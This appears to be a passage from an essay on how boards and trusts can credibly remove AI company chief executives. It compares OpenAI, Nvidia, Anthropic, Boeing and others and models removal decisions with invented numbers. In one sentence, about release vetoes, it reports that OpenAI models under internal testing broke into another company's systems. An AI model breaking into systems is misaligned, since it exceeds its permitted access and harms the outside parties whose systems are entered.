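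Senators can question Huang under oath and rewrite the export rules, but they cannot dismiss him. If the board's investigation turns up something worse, the same ten directors and Huang will decide whether he stays. All ten voted to bring him back, and Jones has said they have "every confidence" in him.

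## What makes a power of removal usable and credible

Five of the companies in this table lost a chief executive under pressure from a board or an owner. The chief executives of OpenAI and Nvidia returned within two weeks.

| Company | Who holds the power | Whom it reaches | Who can override it | Has anyone used it? | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2023 | A majority of the nonprofit's board | Any director and the chief executive | Nobody in law | Yes, against Sam Altman | No, he returned within five days |
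| OpenAI since October 2025 | The Foundation | All company directors, and the chief executive through them | Investors can remove a few directors but not choose new ones | No | – |
| Anthropic | The Trust | Four of seven directors, and the chief executive through them | Employees, over one seat; 85% of the ordinary vote could one day end the Trust | Not as far as outsiders know | – |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | All directors, and Sundar Pichai through them | Nobody | Not against Pichai | – |
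| Meta and SpaceX | The chief executive himself | All other directors | Nobody | Not against himself | – |
| U.S. Steel | The US president | Named decisions and one board seat | Nobody | As a threat, over one plant | The company kept the plant working |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation with 77% of the votes | All directors whom shareholders elect | Nobody | Yes, in 2025 | Yes, so far |
| Ben & Jerry's | The owner, Unilever and then Magnum | The chief executive, and independent directors through eligibility rules | Perhaps a court | Yes, though Unilever says the chief executive resigned | Yes, so far |
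| Boeing | A majority of the board | The chief executive | Shareholders, by electing new directors | Yes, in 2019 | Yes |
| Nvidia | A majority of the board | The chief executive | Shareholders, by electing new directors | Jensen Huang resigned in 2026 | No, he returned after 11 days |

Altman and Huang both co-founded the companies that took them back. The chief executives who were not reinstated, at Novo Nordisk, Ben & Jerry's and Boeing, were salaried managers. Five cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that a founder's following among staff and investors can matter more than the board's legal power to dismiss him. Anthropic's chief executive is also a co-founder, so its trustees could face the same difficulty.

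Boeing's removal of its chief executive is the only one in the table that was clearly over safety, and it came after 346 people had died. Nobody has yet dismissed the head of an AI company to prevent a danger and made the dismissal last.

### Authority and information

A founder's allies will look for legal flaws in his dismissal, so the board's authority has to be clear. Ben & Jerry's independent directors could object to sales in the West Bank, but they had no authority over the chief executive. Unilever gave the business there to the licensee the directors had wanted to drop. OpenAI's directors had the authority they needed to remove Sam Altman in 2023, and his supporters attacked their judgment rather than their right to decide.

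A power of removal is of little use to directors who do not know what is happening in the company. Boeing's board could have dismissed Dennis Muilenburg at any time after the first crash, but much of its information came from him, he said the plane was safe, and the board waited too long. OpenAI's directors no longer trusted Altman, but their evidence came largely from one colleague's memo, and they acted on a case they could not defend in public. Novo Nordisk's foundation avoided both mistakes, partly because its chair had run the company for 16 years and then spent five months as an observer on the board.

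Overseers of an AI company would find this hard to copy because AI models change within months, whereas a retired drug executive's knowledge stays useful for years. The overseers need someone who sees current test results and does not depend on the chief executive for a job.

### Money and second loyalties

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If they dismissed Altman for hiding a danger, they might have to admit that they had missed it themselves, and they could reduce the charity's assets by billions of dollars. Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and is still a director, so Gioino, reporting Jesse Fried's views, overstates the case in writing that Altman selected the current board himself. But most of the other directors joined after Altman had returned to run the company.

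The Novo Nordisk Foundation also depends on its company's profits. This did no harm in 2025, when the foundation wanted what other investors wanted, but it would give the foundation a reason to hesitate before withdrawing a profitable drug. Anthropic's trustees are in a better position because they own no shares. Even so, one left the Trust in August 2026 for an executive job at the company.

Overseers can also be too detached. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research on foundation-owned companies. Some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to help keep the profit motive from taking over the managers, but the companies do better when the directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". According to the article, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to come to feel this way, because they serve one-year terms and two of the first five left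 early. Longer terms would probably help. A trustee who expects to stay for six years has more reason to learn how the models work, and does not need the other trustees' support every year.

### The days after a dismissal

A board needs a successor who has agreed to serve and who supports the decision. OpenAI's directors appointed Mira Murati without making sure of this, and within two days she was working to bring Altman back. Nvidia's board had an interim chief executive but was still searching for a permanent one when investors and the president demanded Huang's return. Novo Nordisk appointed a new chief executive within months, and its foundation named replacement directors on the day the old board agreed to step down.

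The board also needs reasons that it can state in public. After two crashes, the public understood why Boeing needed a new leader. OpenAI's board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and employees had no way to judge whether that was true or serious. At an AI company, the best evidence may be a test result that is unsafe to publish in full, such as one showing that a model can help someone attack a power grid. Before removing the leader, the board could ask two or three outside experts to examine the evidence and confirm in their own names that the danger was real.

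Good reasons for a dismissal will not help if the people who can undo it do not care about them. Nvidia's chair told investors that Huang had broken the code of conduct, and they wanted him back anyway. At OpenAI, employees and Microsoft were able to undo the dismissal. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes some sources of their power. A share sale that OpenAI completed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, and during the crisis some outside investors considered marking their stakes down to zero. Altman had also told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Boeing's main customers, by contrast, wanted new leadership in 2024, and the board faced no revolt.

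A board can probably survive the anger of half the company's staff if the other half keeps working and the company has enough money and computing power for six months. Anthropic is in a better financial position to do this than OpenAI was in 2023, because it has just raised about $117 billion.

### Protection from amendment

A leader who expects to lose a vote can try to change the rules first. Magnum could not remove Ben & Jerry's independent directors, so it changed the rules on who was eligible to serve. Elon Musk's xAI dropped its status as a benefit corporation within a year and a half of its founding, and the public found out a year later. Anyone drafting a protected power of removal should also protect the rules on eligibility, the number of seats and the majority required, and should require public notice of any change.

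OpenAI has the best protection of this kind, because it must tell California's attorney general before its Foundation weakens its own control. But officials who imposed conditions can relax them. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Anthropic's Trust depends on private documents and high voting thresholds. These are harder to negotiate away under political pressure, but no public official is known to have a right to advance notice of a change.

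### Where the conditions conflict

OpenAI's four directors secured the votes to dismiss Altman by keeping their plan secret, but the secrecy left them without allies. Suppose a board consults ten people before a dismissal, and each has a 5% chance of telling the chief executive. The chief executive then has about a 40% chance of hearing of the plan in time to stop it. Consulting only three people lowers the chance to about 14%, but it also means that only three people are ready to defend the decision on the first day.

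Routine work can ease this conflict. Directors who review possible successors every year do not reveal a plan to replace the chief executive by doing so again, and an outside expert who questions engineers every quarter will not alarm anyone by asking about a particular test. Boeing's and OpenAI's boards had no such routines before their crises, so any serious inquiry would have looked like the start of a campaign against the chief executive.

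Protecting overseers' powers from amendment makes it harder to correct bad overseers. Fried and Reiter favor giving investors a "kill switch" but concede that it would make guardians much less able to protect the public. A better solution is to let a court or an attorney general remove a trustee who has clearly abandoned the company's purpose, although an elected attorney general may have political reasons to act or to hold back.

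### A break-even calculation

Some invented numbers show how these conditions affect a board's decision. Let a removal that holds be worth 100 to the public, compared with leaving the chief executive in place, and let a removal that others reverse cost 60. The cost is high because a failed attempt usually drives out the directors who were willing to act, and the chief executive returns with less to fear. If *p* is the chance that the removal holds, its expected value is

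100*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 160*p* − 60.

The board should act only if this is above zero, which means that *p* must exceed 60/160, or 37.5%.

Suppose a removal has a 60% chance of lasting if the staff stay calm, but only a 10% chance if most of them threaten to leave.

| Chance that most staff threaten to leave | Chance that the removal holds | Expected value | Should the board act? |
|---|---|---|---|
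| 0% | 60% | +36 | Yes |
| 20% | 50% | +20 | Yes |
| 45% | 37.5% | 0 | It makes no difference |
| 50% | 35% | −4 | No |
| 80% | 20% | −28 | No |

A chief executive can make the same calculation. Suppose he would gain 10, in his own terms, by skipping a safety test and lose 50 if the board dismissed him for good. The board has a 50% chance of finding out. If the staff would stay calm, he has a 30% chance of being dismissed for good. His expected loss is 15, which is more than he would gain, so he runs the test. If he knows that a walkout is as likely as not, he also knows that a sensible board won't dismiss him, so his expected loss is zero and he skips the test.

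The chief executive's restraint can disappear without anyone walking out or even threatening to. It also disappears suddenly, because a small rise in the chance of a walkout, from 44% to 46%, means that the board should no longer act. He therefore has a good reason to cultivate the staff's loyalty to him personally.

Preparation can restore the board's restraint on the chief executive. If the board had a willing successor and evidence it could publish, the removal might survive a walkout threat 30% of the time instead of 10%. With an even chance of a walkout, the removal would then hold 45% of the time, and the board should remove him. His expected loss would be a little over 11, more than the 10 he stood to gain by skipping the test, so he would run it.

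The result depends heavily on how serious the danger is. If a lasting removal would prevent a catastrophe and was worth 1,000, the board should act whenever the chance of success is above about 6%, even if it is sure that most of the staff would threaten to leave. Employees' loyalty should therefore protect a chief executive who takes minor safety shortcuts much better than one who hides a grave danger. The board again needs independent information to tell which of the two it is dealing with.

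Directors do not know these probabilities in practice. OpenAI's board did not expect the staff to react strongly in 2023, so it presumably thought its chances of success were far better than they were. The chief executive usually knows the staff better than the directors do, and so may not find a power of removal credible even when the directors are most confident in it.

### A safety committee on every board

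Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. It would consist of three independent directors, all experts in the field, and they suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association keep a list of candidates. The committee would recommend AI risk-management rules to the full board, require periodic audits and create a structure for holding managers to the rules. Fan and Nguyen model the committee on a listed company's audit committee, which oversees the accounts, approves the auditors' work in advance and handles employees' complaints about accounting.

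Such a committee would have fixed the most obvious fault at Boeing, where no group of directors was responsible for safety. It would also put experts on boards that now lack them. Anthropic's safety and risk committee, for example, had no AI researcher in October 2026. Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that the rule would cost young companies money, but three directors cost very little compared with training a leading model.

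The proposal is weaker on what happens after the committee finds a problem. Three directors on a board of seven cannot dismiss anyone alone, and a founder with most of the shareholder votes could replace them. The field is also small, so many of the experts would be people who have worked for a competitor or hope to. A rule in one state applies only to companies incorporated there. SpaceX is a Texas corporation and xAI began in Nevada, so a Delaware rule would not have covered either.

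### Changing what employees stand to lose

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders when employees and suppliers with valuable stakes were the greater threat. The OpenAI case strongly supports this, but the Nvidia case supports it less because ordinary shareholders and a president applied most of the pressure.

The article considers paying employees partly according to safety. They would receive more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals, and fewer if it had accidents. An outside body such as Anthropic's Trust would have to judge the results, because managers could easily manipulate them. Some dangers would appear only long after the three years. Such pay would give employees a reason to report a reckless leader, but they would still lose money if the leader's dismissal lowered the share price.

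Companies could instead pay staff and suppliers more in cash, funded by selling special kinds of debt. One is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. Another pays low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's stake. According to the article, too few investors would probably buy this debt. That seems right for companies that need tens of billions of dollars, but a small sale might still fund, for example, a reserve to keep the company running after a dismissal.

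### Published agreements, independent staff and pledges

Anthropic had not published its trust agreement by early October 2026, and OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out its safety committee's powers. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because "they're not required to make very much public". Publication might reveal weak points to people who want to defeat the overseers, but the companies' executives and large investors have probably read the documents already. Secrecy therefore mainly keeps employees and the public from knowing what the overseers may do. Employees would be less likely to treat the replacement of the chief executive's supporters on the board as a coup if they had known for years that trustees could do it. A company that wanted to keep some terms private could let an independent lawyer read the whole agreement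 and publish any serious concerns.

Having their own staff would help the overseers even more. Anthropic's Trust could employ a few researchers who worked alongside the company's safety teams, owned no Anthropic shares and could be fired only by the trustees. Ten researchers at $2 million each would cost $20 million a year, less than 0.02% of what Anthropic has just raised. The OpenAI Foundation should also hire its own staff. It can already ask the company for staff free of charge, but borrowed employees will eventually go back to managers they may have criticized.

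These researchers would sometimes raise false alarms, and engineers might become more guarded around them. Both problems are manageable. Banks and nuclear plants have long worked with resident inspectors, and an overseer is better off with three weak warnings a year than with none.

A chief executive could also promise in advance not to fight his own removal. He would tell the staff that the overseers had the right to dismiss him, that he would not ask anyone to resign in protest, and that he would help his successor for three months. A leader willing to hide a dangerous test result might well break the promise, but breaking a public promise would help to prove the board's case against him. In the invented example, a pledge that cut the chance of a walkout from 50% to 30% would raise the chance of success from 35% to 45%, enough for the board to act.

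The company's largest partners should make a similar promise, because Altman's staff could threaten to leave together only after Microsoft had offered them jobs. A supplier could agree in its contract not to hire a dismissed chief executive or recruit his staff as a group for six months. Lawyers would have to draft this carefully, since agreements between competitors not to hire each other's workers can break antitrust law. A promise only to keep supplying computing power during a change of leadership would raise fewer legal problems.

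### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The accord's four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) notes that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is less impressed and sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

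The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review whether the company is keeping to the Accord. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

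None of the announced commitments requires the auditors to report to a board. The committee could review the company's compliance using a summary written by managers, without meeting the auditor. Boeing's directors also received reports from managers, and those reports contained mostly good news. An auditor will also hesitate to accuse a chief executive who hires, pays and can replace the auditor.

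Boards can solve this problem without waiting for the government. The independent committee should choose the auditor, meet the auditor without managers present at least four times a year, and have to approve any decision to end the contract. The auditor should send the same findings to the Foundation's safety committee at OpenAI and to the trustees at Anthropic. Both bodies would then have information that does not depend on the chief executive. If they ever had to dismiss him, they could cite an outsider's findings instead of screenshots from a colleague.

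Auditors will make less difference at SpaceX and Meta. A committee of SpaceX's board could have proof that Musk had hidden a danger and still be unable to dismiss him. A critical audit of either company might sway regulators or customers, but only if the auditor was free to publish it.

### Would narrower powers work better?

Removing a leader can destroy a company's value, it punishes one person for what may be a whole organization's mistake, and the successor may be worse. For these reasons, someone could reasonably prefer a power to stop particular releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formally asked for delays twice, apparently without resistance, while the attempt to dismiss Altman failed within a week. Fried raised a different objection, telling Gioino that the need to win over a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. When a model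 might be dangerous, however, some delay is often the purpose.

Vetoes also have a better expected value than dismissals. If a delay that holds does 20 units of good and a failed attempt does 5 units of harm, a committee needs only a 20% chance of success to justify trying. It can also practice on small cases, so that employees and investors get used to being refused, whereas nobody can practice dismissing a chief executive.

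Vetoes over releases still leave two large gaps. They don't cover dangers that arise before a release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into another company's systems. Vetoes also leave in office a chief executive who hides the truth about one model and can do the same with the next.

Regulation reaches every company, including those whose founders nobody can remove. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will appoint strong guardians voluntarily, and they warn regulators not to count on it. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI to found their own companies, and neither gave the new company strong guardians. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* similarly concludes that people who believe AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

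But regulators can be slow, and they make mistakes. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and security. Fan and Nguyen note that no agency had put disclosure rules into effect for existing models before President Trump rescinded the order. American regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, even though they had estimated that more crashes would follow without a fix. A company's own overseers can act within hours on information that no regulator has seen.

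Overseers should therefore try delaying a release before dismissing a leader whenever the problem is the model and not the person running the company, but they still need the power to dismiss. If Altman released a model that the safety committee had told him to hold back, the committee could not undo any copying of its outputs or attacks already carried out with it. The Foundation could ask a court or an attorney general to intervene, which might take months, or it could replace him. Knowing that the Foundation could replace him would be a large part of his reason for obeying the committee.
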